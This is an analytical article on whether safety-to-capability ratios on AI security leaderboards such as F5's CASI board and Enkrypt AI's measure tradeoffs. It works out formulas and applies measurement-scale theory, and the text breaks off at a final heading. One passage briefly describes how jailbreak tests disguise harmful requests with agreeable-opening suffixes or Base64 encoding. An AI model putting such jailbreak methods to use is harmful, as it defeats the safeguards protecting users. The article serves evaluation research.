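# Are Ratios of Safety to Capability Scores Meaningful Measures of Tradeoffs?

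## What a safety-to-capability ratio is and what it is asked to show

A safety-to-capability ratio is an AI model's safety score divided by its capability score. The safety score, usually from 0 to 100, measures how well the model resists attacks or avoids harmful behaviour on a set of tests. The capability score summarises how well the model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning or practical work. Some people use a risk score instead of a safety score, often 100 minus the safety score, which gives a risk-to-capability ratio. Most of the models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

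Some public leaderboards publish numbers that combine safety and capability scores. F5, an American network and application security company, acquired one such leaderboard when it bought the AI security firm CalypsoAI. The leaderboard's safety score is the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which, according to F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), measures how vulnerable a model is to prompt injection (instructions inserted into the text it reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get it to break its rules). The leaderboard also lists an average of ordinary benchmark results and a Risk-to-Performance Ratio (RTP).

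F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes RTP as "insight into the tradeoff between model safety and performance". F5 Labs, the company's research arm, writes more specifically in the notes to its public data that RTP helps to illustrate "whether increased capability comes with disproportionate risk". Whether any single ratio of this kind can show either of these things depends first on what goes into the two scores.

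### Where the two scores come from

A typical safety test starts with a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for jailbreaks. A tester disguises a harmful request, say by adding a suffix that tells the model to open with an agreeable phrase, or by rewriting the request in Base64, a way of encoding text. A judge, which may be a person, a keyword search or another language model, marks the model's answer 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. The attack success rate is the share of answers marked 1. The tester also has to choose whether to count a single try at each request or the best of many, and counting the best of many will usually give a higher rate for the same model.

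A simple safety score would be 100 minus the attack success rate. CASI also weighs how severe an attack is and how much sophistication it takes. CalypsoAI (2025) explained why with two hypothetical models that each fall to 30% of attacks. For the weak model, all of these are plain-text attacks. For the strong model, 26 of the 30 points come from complex attacks and only 4 from plain ones. CASI gives the weak model 56 and the strong model 84. The reasoning seems sensible, but it means that the choice of weights can account for a 28-point difference in safety scores between models with the same attack success rate.

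Averaging can also combine very different scores into one number. In a typical case, *SafeRI*, a 2026 paper on making image-reading language models safer, reports a safety average of 86.56 for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. The average covers five tests, including one on which the model scores 99.62 and another on which it scores 52.33.

Other organisations report their results differently. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, averages six tests into a Risk Index on which lower is safer, and CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes separate leaderboards for text and vision ability. The consortium MLCommons uses grades from Poor to Excellent, which can't be divided to form a ratio. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system.

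Capability scores are averages too. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Most of the evaluations count only the model's first attempt at a task. One gives no credit for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail, so the capability score already depends a little on safety.

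The ratio depends heavily on the choice of tests. F5's *CASI Leaderboard* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.50% for performance in April 2025 and at 44.44% in May. Between those two editions, F5 switched to a new set of seven benchmarks. The model's CASI score went from 94.3 to 94.88.

People combine safety and capability scores into one number mostly because they have to choose a model. F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026) is addressed to chief information security officers, who must decide which models to approve, which vendors to trust and whether a cheaper model is an acceptable swap. F5 found a 78-point difference in CASI between two small models of the same family, Qwen3-2B and Qwen3-4B, so a swap is a real concern. An officer with thirty candidates and separate safety and capability scores doesn't yet have a ranking, because the two scores order the models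 differently. Combining them into a single number always gives a ranking, but it may not rank the models by anything the officer cares about.

### Three questions inside the word "tradeoff"

People who ask about a tradeoff between safety and capability may mean its direction, its proportion or its marginal rate, and the answers can differ for the same models.

The simplest sense of "tradeoff" is directional, meaning that safety falls as capability rises. F5 often uses the word this way. In May 2025, after average CASI scores had dropped by about 6%, the leaderboard's commentary concluded that model makers were "favouring performance over security", although a month earlier the same team had attributed part of the decline to its own improved attacks. In November 2025, F5 Labs praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for security "without the traditional capability tradeoff".

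The evidence is mixed on whether safety and capability scores move in opposite directions. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety fell as helpfulness rose across every training set-up it tried, with an R² of 0.77, meaning that one score statistically accounts for about 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once only moved the model along the same downward line. Helpfulness isn't quite the same as capability, though. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that among agents that operate a computer through long tasks, models that were better at following instructions tended to behave more safely.

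Some of this disagreement may arise because benchmarks differ on whether incompetence counts as safety. In September 2025, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5 models had the best CASI score and the largest had the worst. F5 attributed this to small models often being unable to follow the layered logic of an advanced jailbreak, so the attack fails. *LPS-Bench*, by contrast, excludes runs in which an agent failed to carry out the task, which removes at least one way for an incapable agent to appear safe.

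Even a single technique can affect safety and capability differently depending on the model and the training data. SafeLoRA is meant to keep a model safe during further training on new data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that it made Meta's Llama models safer but less capable on all four training sets. With a set of maths problems, Qwen models improved in both safety and accuracy, but with a set of science questions, Qwen-8B got worse on both.

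Risk is proportional to capability if the graph of one against the other is a straight line through zero, so that doubling capability doubles risk. If risk triples when capability doubles, it is "disproportionate", to use F5 Labs' word literally. This is a separate issue from whether risk rises or falls as capability grows, since risk can rise with capability but grow much more slowly. Proportionality only makes sense if both scores have a zero that means "none", which is far from obvious for test results.

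The marginal rate is how much safety a model loses for a given gain in capability, starting from where it is now. This rate can change as the model improves. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B revise its own answers for up to 20 cycles and tracked the answers' quality and their drift from the original goals. The earliest gains in quality came with almost no drift. The drift per unit of quality gained had risen by the second or third cycle, and then it levelled off. An average over the whole run would hide this change, and someone deciding whether to allow one more cycle needs the current rate.

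All three questions involve comparing at least two models, or two versions of one model, so one model's ratio can't answer any of them by itself. Anyone who uses ratios to answer them must be hoping that comparing several models' ratios will reveal the pattern.

### Three invented models

Suppose a leaderboard lists three models, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar, with risk counted as 100 minus safety.

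| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk | Safety ÷ capability | Risk ÷ capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 | 80 | 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Birch | 40 | 84 | 16 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Cedar | 60 | 82 | 18 | 1.37 | 0.30 |

From Ash to Birch, capability rises by 20 points and safety by 4, a marginal rate of +0.2 safety points per capability point. The safety-to-capability ratio, which divides the total scores, nevertheless falls by almost half, from 4.00 to 2.10. Someone looking only at that ratio would conclude that the capability gain had greatly reduced safety.

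The risk column shows the same kind of conflict between Birch and Cedar. The risk-to-capability ratio improves from 0.40 to 0.30, but risk itself gets worse by 2 points. The questions of direction, proportion and marginal rate therefore have different answers. Safety falls, but the increase in risk is not disproportionate, since risk grew by 12.5% and capability by 50%. The marginal rate is a loss of 0.1 safety points for each point of capability gained. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the buyer wants to do with Cedar.

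On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, each model is a point. A model's quotient is the slope of the line from the origin to its point, and the marginal rate is the slope of the line from one model's point to the next. The mismatch arises because these are different lines, and one can slope up while the other slopes down.

The exact relation is a standard piece of calculus. Write S for safety and C for capability, and suppose that safety varies smoothly with capability. Then the slope of the quotient is

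d(S/C)/dC = (1/C) × (dS/dC − S/C).

The ratio rises with capability only when the marginal rate, dS/dC, is greater than the ratio itself. Ash's ratio is 4, so a model with 20 more points of capability would need 80 more points of safety to keep the ratio level. That would put its safety score at 160, on a scale that stops at 100. The ratio can therefore fall even when safety stays flat or improves.

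### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Pareto dominance is a way to compare the three models without dividing one score by the other. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Birch dominates Ash because it is both safer and more capable, and Cedar also dominates Ash. Neither Birch nor Cedar dominates the other, because Birch is safer and Cedar is more capable. The models that no other model dominates, here Birch and Cedar, make up the Pareto frontier.

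Anyone who cares only about these two scores, and wants more of both, can rule out Ash, yet the safety-to-capability ratio ranks it first. The risk-to-capability ratio can't produce that error, because lower risk divided by higher capability never gives a larger number. However, it ranks Cedar above Birch, and dominance alone doesn't justify that choice, which depends on how much 2 points of safety are worth.

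Real leaderboards have frontiers too, sometimes with only one or two models. In the top ten that F5 Labs published in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had both the highest CASI score (98.01) and the highest performance (59.90%). It therefore dominated the other nine, and a buyer who considered only those two scores faced no tradeoff. A month earlier, the frontier had two models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 for safety and 53.40% for performance, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.67 and 55.70%. Choosing Opus over Sonnet meant giving up 3.41 points of safety for 2.30 points of performance, or about 1.5 points of safety for each point of performance.

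The problem with Ash also occurs with real numbers. *SafeRI* compared several ways of making Qwen3.5-9B safer and measured the model's general ability after each. The paper's own method intervenes selectively as the model writes. "Always-on LoRA" applies a small set of extra weights all the time. DPO (direct preference optimization) retrains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows the quotients.

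| Version of the model | General ability | Safety | Safety ÷ ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.85 | 86.56 | 1.28 |
| *SafeRI* | 67.64 | 88.88 | 1.31 |
| Always-on LoRA | 60.44 | 89.41 | 1.48 |
| DPO | 44.95 | 88.85 | 1.98 |

From the original model to *SafeRI*, safety rose by 2.32 points and general ability fell by 0.21, a gain of about 11 points of safety per point of ability lost. From *SafeRI* to always-on LoRA, safety rose by another 0.53 points and general ability fell by 7.20, a gain of about 0.07 per point lost. A developer would want to know these marginal rates, which differ by a factor of about 150. The quotient rises at both steps, so it doesn't show that the second step gained far less safety for the ability lost. *SafeRI* and always-on LoRA both dominate DPO, which has the highest quotient in the table because it removed a third of the model's general ability.

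## Working out how a published score is computed

F5 prints RTP to two decimal places for every model on its boards but describes it only in words. In the notes for its public data, F5 Labs calls it "a ratio" and cites F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* as the source for the method. *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* has a long paragraph on CASI and one line on RTP, which F5 repeated in a February 2026 press release. F5 doesn't give a formula in any of the three or say whether a high RTP is good. The name doesn't settle the question, although a high ratio of risk to performance ought to be bad.

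You can often recover a formula from a table of results, since each row gives the inputs and the output. Here is the CASI board that F5 Labs published in August 2026. The CASI, performance and RTP columns are F5's figures. The "Formula" column is 0.6 × CASI/100 + 0.4 × performance/100, and the last column is CASI divided by performance.

| Model | CASI | Performance (%) | RTP | Formula | CASI ÷ performance |
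|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 | 59.9 | 0.83 | 0.828 | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.68 | 56.3 | 0.79 | 0.793 | 1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.62 | 41.7 | 0.75 | 0.753 | 2.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.40 | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.679 | 4.11 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 94.65 | 37.8 | 0.72 | 0.719 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 93.18 | 33.7 | 0.69 | 0.694 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 92.37 | 16.6 | 0.62 | 0.621 | 5.56 |
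| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.68 | 17.6 | 0.62 | 0.620 | 5.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.56 | 45.6 | 0.73 | 0.726 | 1.99 |
| MiniMax M3 | 89.79 | 44.4 | 0.72 | 0.716 | 2.02 |

### Recovering the formula

Claude Fable 5 has the highest CASI (98.0), performance (59.9) and RTP (0.83). Its CASI divided by its performance is 1.64, its performance divided by its CASI is 0.61, and its risk (100 minus CASI) divided by its performance is 0.03, so RTP isn't any of these obvious quotients. When CASI and performance are written as fractions (0.980 and 0.599), RTP lies between them, as an average would. The same is true in the other nine rows.

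A plain average would give Fable 0.79, which is too low. Perhaps the two scores have different weights:

RTP = a × CASI/100 + b × performance/100.

Two rows are enough to solve for a and b, and the calculation is easiest with two rows that have nearly the same value for one score. Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by only 0.61 points of CASI, but by 36.2 points of performance and 0.15 of RTP. Each point of performance therefore adds about 0.004 to RTP, so b is about 0.4. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.600 and b = 0.404. Since F5 rounds RTP, 0.6 and 0.4 are the natural guess, and with those weights the formula's results, once rounded, match the printed RTP in all ten rows.

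Ten matches would be weak evidence if many other formulas matched too. Because of rounding, each row alone fits a range of weights, but if the weights add up to 1, all ten rows fit only when the weight on CASI is between 0.598 and 0.602. A weighted geometric average, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, gives Haiku 0.55, far too low to match the 0.68 that F5 published.

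The formula also fits tables that were not used to find it. F5 has a companion board for its Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), which measures how well a model resists multi-step attacks by autonomous agents. With ARS in place of CASI, the formula fits all ten rows of the August 2026 ARS board. It also fits 59 of the 60 rows on the CASI boards from March to August 2026. The exception is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in May, where F5 printed 0.77 and the formula gives 0.71. The 0.77 is probably a typing error, because the formula does fit the same model's RTP on that month's ARS board, with the same performance figure.

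The formula fits 127 of the 129 rows since July 2025, excluding February 2026, whose table repeats April's. Checking rows against a recovered formula is a decent way to find errors such as the second miss, GPT-5.1 in December 2025. That row lists a CASI of 80.32, a performance of 70.3% and an RTP of 0.65, but the formula gives 0.76. A month later F5 listed GPT-5.1's performance as 42.9%, and using that figure in the December row gives exactly 0.65. F5 seems to have calculated the RTP from one performance figure and printed another, perhaps because the two belong to different settings of the model.

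The same approach works on the neighbouring column, Cost of Security, which F5 describes as the cost of running the model relative to its CASI. Multiplying the August values by CASI/100 gives 60.0 for Fable, 30.0 for Opus 5, 12.0 for Sonnet 5 and 6.0 for Haiku 4.5. These are almost certainly list prices, because they are so round. So Cost of Security is a quotient, price divided by CASI, while the column with "ratio" in its name is a weighted average. F5 Labs may have mixed up the two columns once. Its commentary for November 2025 gives Haiku 4.5 a price of "$0.74/M tokens", but 0.74 was the model's RTP that month, and its Cost of Security was 6.26.

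All of this is inferred from F5's printed figures, not from a statement by F5. F5 could be using a more complicated procedure that gives the same results, but after 127 matches, that procedure would have to be nearly equivalent in practice.

### RTP before July 2025

SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard AI models* (2025) reports that CalypsoAI launched the leaderboard in February 2025 with a dozen models. CalypsoAI's announcement described RTP as a new metric that "balances security resilience against model effectiveness". The early RTP scores were not weighted averages, although that description would fit one.

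In CalypsoAI's March 2025 edition, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash has a CASI of 29.79, a performance of 66.7% and an RTP of 0.92. That RTP ranks second among the fourteen models, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.93, although Gemini 1.5 Flash resists attacks far worse than most of the models ranked below it. The later formula would give it an RTP of 0.45.

No sensible formula based on the two printed scores could produce the RTP column. GPT-4o was safer and more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had a lower RTP (0.52 against 0.82), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safer and more capable than GPT-4o and had a higher RTP. RTP therefore didn't consistently rise or fall as both scores increased.

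Part of the explanation may be that CalypsoAI didn't update the RTP column. The eleven models on both the February and March boards kept the same RTP even though their CASI scores changed. Gemini 1.5 Flash's CASI score fell from 73.06 to 29.79, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 72.76 to 18.73. But the February scores don't fit the later formula either, which would have given Gemini 1.5 Flash an RTP of 0.71 that month.

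From April to June 2025, a weighted geometric average fits all 30 rows:

RTP = (CASI/100)^0.6 × (performance/100)^0.4.

The weights are the ones F5 uses now, but the scores are multiplied instead of added. The published scores fit the present formula from July 2025 on. Between June and July, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CASI fell from 93.27 to 92.67 and its performance stayed at 44.4%, yet its RTP rose from 0.69 to 0.73. A customer following the model would have seen an improvement that came entirely from the change of formula. The July notes on CalypsoAI (2025)'s leaderboard page list a new type of attack and a new source for the performance scores, but no change to RTP.

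RTP values from before and after July 2025 therefore aren't comparable, and the values from February and March 2025 are best ignored.

### What a weighted average can't show

The current RTP goes up whenever either score goes up. That's reasonable for an overall grade, but it means RTP can't show whether risk is disproportionate, which is what F5 Labs suggests using it for.

On the August board, GPT-5.6 Terra's performance is 1.9 times Claude Haiku 4.5's, and its risk is 3.6 times Haiku's (9.44 against 2.60). If these scores can be compared as ratios, this is the pattern that "disproportionate" describes. Yet Terra's RTP is higher than Haiku's (0.73 against 0.68), because its 21.9 extra points of performance raise the average more than its 6.84 fewer points of CASI lower it.

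The formula uses a fixed exchange rate between safety and performance. One point of CASI adds 0.006 to RTP and one point of performance adds 0.004, so a point of CASI is always worth 1.5 points of performance. In July 2026, choosing Claude Opus 4.8 over Claude Sonnet 5 meant giving up 3.41 points of CASI for 2.30 points of performance. Opus would have needed a performance lead of 5.1 points to match Sonnet's RTP, so Sonnet scored higher, by 0.77 to 0.76. The exchange rate is F5's assumption about what buyers want, and a bank and a games studio would presumably choose different weights. It doesn't measure how safety and capability are related in the models.

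Most of the differences in RTP between the ten models on the August board come from performance, even though CASI has the larger weight. CASI ranges over 8.2 points, which can move RTP by about 0.05, while performance ranges over 43.3 points, which can move it by about 0.17. CASI's range is narrow partly because F5 shows only the ten models with the best CASI scores.

The models outside the top ten are more varied, and one of them shows how much information the average loses. F5 Labs (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zai, had a performance of 51.1%, close to that of Claude Opus 4.8, but a CASI of only 46.58. The formula gives it an RTP of 0.48. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b had the same RTP on the June board, with a CASI of 64.33 and a performance of 24.5%. Their RTPs don't reveal that GLM-5.2 is a strong model with weak defences, while GPT-OSS 120b is a weak model with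 middling ones. F5 Labs rightly quoted the two scores separately when discussing GLM-5.2.

### The quotient that the name suggests

Taking "ratio" literally and dividing CASI by performance, as in the last column of the August table, gives nearly the reverse of a sensible ranking. Fable, which dominates the other nine models, has the lowest quotient (1.64). GPT-5.4 Mini has the highest (5.56), although it has the lowest performance and six other models have a better CASI.

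This also happens beyond the top and bottom of the list. Ten models make 45 pairs, and in 28 of those pairs one model dominates the other. The quotient ranks the dominated model higher in all 28.

The result is so lopsided because performance varies far more than CASI on this board. Fable's CASI is 6% higher than GPT-5.4 Mini's, but its performance is 261% higher. A developer whose model already scored close to 100 for safety could keep the model's quotient from falling only by limiting its capability, and it would be strange for a buyer's guide to reward that.

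If we divide risk by performance instead, Fable ranks first, as it should. That is also what "Risk-to-Performance Ratio" literally means, although F5 doesn't publish this quotient.

### Enkrypt AI's performance-to-risk ratio

Enkrypt AI, another AI security company, published an actual quotient. The company launched its leaderboard in May 2024 (Jacob 2024, *Enkrypt AI Unveils LLM Safety Leaderboard*), nine months before CalypsoAI launched its own.

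Enkrypt AI defined "Performance vs Risk" as a model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, divided by its "NIST Risk Score". The risk tests follow AI risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Enkrypt attacked each model in five areas: bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The risk score is the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. A model with an MMLU score of 80 and a risk score of 20 would get 4.

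The leaderboard also rated each model from 0 to 5, with three reference points: a risk score of 0 is rated 5, 25 is rated 3, and 62.5 is rated 0. These points lie on the straight line 5 − 0.08 × risk, so the rating is the risk score on another scale and does not depend on performance.

Enkrypt divides performance by risk, so a higher score is better and a model can't lower its score by improving on either measure. But when risk is small, a slight change in it can move the score a lot. F5's August scores can illustrate this, using 100 minus CASI as the risk score. Fable would get 30.1, Claude Sonnet 5 would get 17.5 and Claude Opus 5 would get 10.6. Opus has 14.6 points more performance than Sonnet, but Sonnet scores higher because its risk is 2.38 against Opus's 5.32. If Fable's risk fell by one more point, from 1.99 to 0.99, its score would double. To get the same gain from performance,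 it would need a performance score of about 120%. At a risk of 25, a one-point fall raises the score by only 4%. It's hard to think of a buyer who would value a one-point fall in risk so differently at those two levels.

Enkrypt may since have dropped the measure. In September 2025 the leaderboard still listed Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, as the safest model and the one with the best ratio of performance to risk. By July 2026, Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard*, a page in the company's documentation, described a risk score averaged over four categories (jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity) and didn't mention a ratio to performance.

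### Lines of equal score

You can see how a formula will behave before looking at any data by graphing safety (vertical) against capability (horizontal) and drawing lines that each connect all the combinations with the same score. The slope of a line is the rate at which the formula trades safety against capability.

For a weighted sum such as RTP, the lines of equal score are straight, parallel and sloping down. A model can lose two points of safety, gain three of capability and keep the same score. This rate is the same everywhere, so going from a CASI of 50 to 51 counts for as much as going from 98 to 99.

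For safety divided by capability, the lines are also straight, but they fan out from the origin and slope up. A model that becomes more capable also has to become safer to stay on the same line, because the formula penalizes capability. This penalty causes all 28 wrong rankings. Anyone can spot it without a leaderboard by checking the slope, because the lines have to slope down if the buyer wants more of both safety and capability.

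Capability divided by risk passes that test. Its lines start at the top left corner, where safety is 100 and capability is 0, and spread out downwards. They are crowded together near the top, so a tiny change in risk can greatly change a very safe model's score.

If the score is a product, safety times capability, the lines of equal score also slope down, but they are curved. The exchange rate depends on the ratio between the model's two scores. One point of safety is worth about 0.6 points of capability for Fable, but only about 0.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini, which is very safe and not very capable. Adding a point to the lower score therefore raises the product more than adding a point to the higher one. The geometric average that CalypsoAI used in spring 2025 works the same way. Under that formula, a point of CASI was worth about 0.7 points of performance for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The switch to a sum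 in July raised this to 1.5.

### Which useless model would win?

Another quick check is to score an imaginary model that nobody would want, such as a program that refuses every request. No jailbreak can succeed against it, so its safety score is 100, and its capability score is 0.

| Formula | Score of the program that always refuses | Value of one safety point, in capability points, for Claude Fable 5 |
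|---|---|---|
| Safety ÷ capability | No upper limit as capability approaches 0 | Negative: capability counts against the model |
| Capability ÷ risk | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) | About 30 |
| 0.6 × safety + 0.4 × capability | 0.60 on RTP's scale | 1.5 |
| Safety × capability | 0 | About 0.6 |

If the score is safety divided by capability, a program that refuses every request has an undefined score, because its capability score is zero. If it got one per cent of the capability questions right by accident, its score would be about 100, while the highest score on F5's August leaderboard is 5.56.

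Enkrypt's quotient, a model's MMLU score divided by its risk score, has a similar weakness, though it favors a slightly different model. A program that replies "A" to everything would score about 25 on MMLU, because each question has four possible answers. It would also be useless for writing malware or planning an attack. If no attack succeeded, its risk score would be zero and its ratio infinite. Even if it failed an occasional bias test and had a risk score of 0.1, its ratio would be 250. A good model with an MMLU score of 90 and a risk score of 5 would get 18.

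RTP has this problem too, but less severely. The refusing program would get 0.60, which would put it last on the August 2026 board. In June 2026, though, it would have beaten five of the ten models, including GPT-5.5 at 0.55. The opposite extreme, a model as capable as Fable that gives in to every attack, would get only 0.24.

A product gives both of these models zero. CalypsoAI's formula did too in spring 2025, but the switch to a weighted sum in July removed that protection. Even with a product, though, a high enough capability score can make up for poor safety. A model with a capability score of 99 that failed to resist half of all attacks, giving it a safety score of 50, would score 4,950. That is slightly more than the 4,920 for a model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 82. A buyer who could never accept the less safe model would need a minimum safety score as well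 as a formula.

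## Checking whether the two scores can be divided

A formula can have sensible lines of equal score and still give a meaningless result if its inputs are on scales that don't support division. If it's 20°C in Rome and 10°C in Oslo, Rome isn't twice as hot, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio changes because each scale puts zero at an arbitrary point. Dividing a safety score by a capability score may have the same problem, depending on whether their zeros are also arbitrary.

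### Stevens's kinds of scale

The standard theory comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), a reply to a British committee that had spent seven years arguing about whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numbers to things according to rules, and sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

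| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swapping labels one for one | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, counts |

Stevens wrote that if you can add a constant to every value on a scale and the scale still works, that is "proof positive that we are not concerned with a ratio scale". "Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale.

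A claim about scores is safe to make if it stays true under every change that the scores' scales allow. The examples below apply this test to claims about three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| Claim | Changes it survives |
|---|---|
| Birch dominates Ash | Anything that keeps the order of each score |
| Ash to Birch gained more safety per point of capability than Birch to Cedar | Multiplying either score, adding a constant to either |
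| Birch has a higher weighted average than Ash | Adding a constant to either score, multiplying both by the same number |
| Birch has a higher safety-to-capability ratio than Cedar | Multiplying either score |
| Risk doubles when capability doubles | Multiplying either score |

Dominance needs only ordinal scales and marginal rates need interval scales, but quotients and proportionality need a true zero on both scores. RTP is a weighted average, so it doesn't need true zeros, but it does depend on the size of the units. If a new test suite cut every performance score by a quarter, a weight of 0.4 on performance would have the effect of a weight of 0.3 on the old scores.

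### How a shift of zero reverses a ranking

Suppose model 1 has the higher quotient, so that S₁/C₁ > S₂/C₂. Multiplying every safety score by a positive number a and every capability score by a positive number c multiplies each quotient by a/c, so model 1 still has the higher quotient.

Now add a constant k to every safety score instead. As long as the capability scores are positive, model 1 stays ahead only if

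S₁C₂ − S₂C₁ > k(C₁ − C₂).

The left side is a fixed positive number. Unless the two models are equally capable, some k makes the right side larger, and model 2 then has the higher ratio. Adding k to the capability scores gives a similar condition, with k(S₂ − S₁) on the right.

Even a realistic shift can change which of the three invented models has the highest quotient. Ash had the highest before. Suppose a bank refuses any model with a safety score below 78 and therefore counts safety from 78 upwards. The safety scores drop from 80, 84 and 82 to 2, 6 and 4, and the quotients become 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07. Birch overtakes Ash, although neither the models nor the gaps between their safety scores have changed.

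Adding a large enough constant to either score can determine how the ratio ranks the models. Adding a million to every capability score makes the ratio rank them by safety, while adding a million to every safety score makes it rank them from least to most capable.

### Do the numbers need to know where they came from?

Many statisticians think Stevens's rules are too strict. The most famous objection is a comic story by Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, an American exam company. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952), Lord had already defended using the usual statistics on test scores against what he called a popular "libel".

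*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) describes a professor who sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers in the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only labels, so nobody may average them. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

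The statistician's conclusion is clearly a good one, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) argue in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that it is about the machine and so doesn't refute Stevens. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but their average also measures how biased the machine is towards low numbers, and that bias has an interval scale. The relevant scale is that of the property you draw a conclusion about.

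Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) side with Lord in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, but their practical advice is close to this. They describe a raffle in which tickets were numbered in order of arrival and the winning number was 126. One guest used the number as a label, to see if she had won, and then as a count, remarking that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. They argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else you know. They would let an analyst calculate anything, as long as the analyst then checks whether the data could plausibly have the kind of scale the conclusion needs.

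A model that gets 60 out of 100 benchmark questions right has twice as many right answers as a model that gets 30, since counts have a true zero, but that doesn't show it is twice as capable. Stevens's later classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, puts counts under ratio scales and raw test scores under ordinal scales, even though a raw score is often a count of right answers. Someone who divides by a capability score to find out whether risk is disproportionate wants a conclusion about capability, so a score of zero would have to mean no capability.

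### Where benchmark scores start and stop

On a multiple-choice test, guessing alone earns marks, as with the program that answers "A" to everything. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the science test GPQA offers four options per question and MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU, offers ten, which puts their guessing floors at about 25% and 10%. The classic correction moves the guessing score, g, to zero:

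corrected score = 100 × (score − g) / (100 − g).

Two models might score 40 and 70 on a four-option test and have risk scores of 10 and 20. Risk doubles while capability rises by a factor of only 1.75, so the extra risk looks disproportionate. Correcting for guessing changes the capability scores to 20 and 60, so capability triples and the same doubling of risk looks modest. The correction is also imperfect because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, when the model may be able to rule out two options.

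The floor is smaller in an index with few multiple-choice questions. GPQA had a weight of 6% in the June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so guessing was worth about 1.5 points. That is 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's performance score on F5's August board and 9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's. Another 4% of the index rewarded models for not making up facts, and the program that always refuses would presumably get all 4 of those points.

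Tests also have a ceiling. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June because it no longer separated the best models, and dropped GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two models that both score 97% may differ greatly on harder questions. If someone divides risk by a score that has hit its ceiling, any further rise in risk will look disproportionate, because the score can't rise with the model's capability.

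Some tests have no natural zero. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, had the largest weight in the June index, at 20%. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of these predictions. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose to set human performance at 1,000, which put Claude Fable 5 at 1,818 and GPT-5.5 at 1,531. Dividing those ratings makes Fable 1.19 times as good. Measured from the human level, the scores are 818 and 531, which makes Fable 1.54 times as good. For AA-Briefcase, another test with Elo ratings, Artificial Analysis counts from 500. Doing the same here would make Fable 1.28 times as good. The gap is 287 points in each case, and under the usual Elo formula this means that judges should prefer Fable's work about 84% of the time.

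Accuracy can reasonably be reported as either a percentage or log-odds. Statisticians often convert a success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), partly because percentages bunch up near the ends. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A 50% success rate has log-odds of zero, and lower rates have negative log-odds. If we treat F5's August performance scores as success rates, the log-odds are 0.40 for Fable, 0.25 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.34 for Claude Sonnet 5. Dividing the models' CASI scores by these gives 244, 374 and −291, which are useless for ranking the models.

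### Abilities estimated by item response theory

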